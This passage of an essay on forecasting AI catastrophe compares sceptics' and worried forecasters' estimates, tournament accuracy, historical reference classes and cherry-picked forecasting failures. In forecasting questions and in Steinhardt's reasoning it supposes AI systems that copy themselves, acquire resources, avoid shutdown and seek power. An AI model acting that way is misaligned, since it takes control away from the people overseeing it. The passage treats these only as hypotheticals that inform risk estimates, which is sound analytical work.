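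Neither multiplication shows which outcome should be the default. The record of past technologies supports survival as the default if AI belongs with those technologies, but participants who started from the extinct mammals thought it didn't.

The sceptics' answers suggest that a demonstration would move them much more than another argument. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what people would think if, by 2030, an independent evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. A worried participant who started at 22.9 percent would rise to 30.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.5, partly because that person already thought the finding fairly likely.

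But such ratios are unstable. Another question was about two separate events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, they treated such events as one of the worst possible signs, but when they spent about an hour, the median worried participant expected them to lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 28.4 to 17 percent. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Experts disagree about whether a deadly AI incident should raise or lower the risk, so a ratio of 5 for a theoretical argument is at best a rough guess.

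The gap between sceptics and worried participants narrowed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median worried participant gave 40 percent. The ratio between their odds fell from about 200 to 1.6. Because the question changed both the period and the outcome, the result doesn't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

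Other answers suggest that the worried participants and the sceptics disagreed partly about how fast change would come. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many sceptics treated the history of slow change as evidence about when AI would become dangerous, and as much weaker evidence that it never would. Some also considered a 1 percent risk very high, so a low forecast didn't necessarily mean they were relaxed about AI.

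### The first forecasts to come due

The collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts also gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's view, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers think this result would be puzzling if participants had been carefully updating on evidence, but less puzzling if they had been trying to confirm what they already believed.

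By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared forecasters' scores. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This counts in favour of the outside view, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules tend to work well.

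In AI, however, both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

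The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would probably have missed all four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the results were independent. If they amount to a single case, the ratio is closer to 3. People who worry about AI can overcount linked cases as easily as people who cite 24 past technologies.

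In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in the comparison because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow as well.

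None of this shows who is right about the risk of catastrophe. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a different survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later.

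Some sceptics put the danger centuries away because they expected AI to develop slowly, and faster progress gives them a reason to expect some of it sooner. Sceptics who relied on society's ability to respond, or who doubted that AI would acquire dangerous goals, have learned much less, because a mathematics medal is evidence about neither. In 2026, experts still didn't regard catastrophe as the likely result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 2 percent for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

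### Other reference classes

The worried group's comparison with extinct mammals is also an outside view, but it gives a very different base rate from the record of technologies. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives yearly rates for two reference classes, events that killed a large share of humanity and extinctions of other species. The table extends these rates to 2100, assuming they stay constant.

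| Reference class | Outcome | Rate | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 | At least 1% of people die within ten years | 2% a year | 78% |
| The same events | At least 10% of people die | 0.2% a year | 14% |
| Species in the fossil record | Extinction | 1 in a million a year | 0.007% |
| Mammals from 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, as humans spread | Extinction | 34% over the whole period | (not comparable) |

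A forecaster using only base rates could therefore start anywhere from well below one in 10,000 to one in three. These rates are also for different outcomes. For example, an epidemic that kills 10 percent of people may leave every government in place.

All these classes have the same sampling problems as the list of technologies. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely, because recorded catastrophes increase in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The events are also linked. Famine weakened people before some of the worst epidemics, and war, disease and hunger combined in the fall of China's Ming dynasty. The eleven catastrophes since 1500 that met the 1 percent threshold may therefore amount to fewer independent cases.

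The extinct mammals are an even more extreme example. Thousands of species faced the spread of humans, but because humans were the only species displacing them, the sample is close to one for what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Climate change also contributed to many of the extinctions, which makes even that one case hard to interpret. Losses were smallest in Africa, where mammals had evolved alongside humans. Someone could argue from this that people will be safer if AI develops gradually among them, but the evidence comes from the same single case.

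Steinhardt looks for what the causes of past catastrophes had in common. He notes that many technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe by his definition, so novelty alone does not raise the risk far above the base rate. The worst events usually involved something that could copy itself, such as a disease, or large groups of people acting together. He considers AI more worrying than most inventions because it can copy itself and might learn to coordinate and seek power. These features are a better basis for a likelihood ratio than novelty because they were present when things went badly, although diseases and armies differ from software in many other ways.

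A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes has to give each some weight. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the right class is past technologies, which implies a 2 percent risk, and gives the other 10 percent to extinct mammals, which implies a 34 percent risk. The combined risk is 5.2 percent, and about two thirds of it comes from the mammals, even though the forecaster thinks they are probably the wrong class. Small doubts about the reference class can therefore matter more than the choice between Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's. They also make it hard to defend a very low estimate from past technologies alone.

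### Failures that people went looking for

Those who worry about AI sometimes cite other cases, in which experts dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, just before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They also cite Enrico Fermi, who called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 but produced one within four years, and Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima.

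In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird questions how much these cases show. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so it helped cause its own failure. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10 percent, and events with a 10 percent chance do happen. The evidence for Wright's forecast is a story he told in 1908, after he had succeeded. Governments kept atomic weapons work secret, which made it unusually easy for outsiders to miss. Ord himself gives several of these qualifications in his footnotes.

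Aird mainly objects to how the cases were chosen, because people who look for failed forecasts will find some even if experts are nearly always right. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident forecasts that some technology was impossible or far away. If they were right 99 percent of the time, there is still about a 99 percent chance that at least four forecasts failed. If they were right 1 percent of the time, four failures are practically certain. Finding four examples therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and barely helps distinguish excellent experts from terrible ones. If someone had drawn four forecasts at random and all had failed, the ratio would be about 96 million.

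The same reasoning applies to lists of alarms that came to nothing. A compiler can find plenty of examples whether half of all alarms are false or nearly all are. A list of either kind is strong evidence only if its compiler chose the cases before knowing how they turned out.

Aird agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky that experts' confident dismissals don't justify ignoring a technology, and some readers thought he had strengthened their case. One replied that if a forecast can prompt the discovery that refutes it, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky had claimed. Another argued that an expert who says "remote" but means 10 percent misleads listeners about as badly as one whose forecast is wrong.

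When Fermi gave his figure, the physicist Isidor Rabi told him that 10 percent wasn't remote if people might die of it. Someone who counts all 24 technologies as independent successes and gives the argument against AI a likelihood ratio of 5 also gets a probability close to 10 percent.
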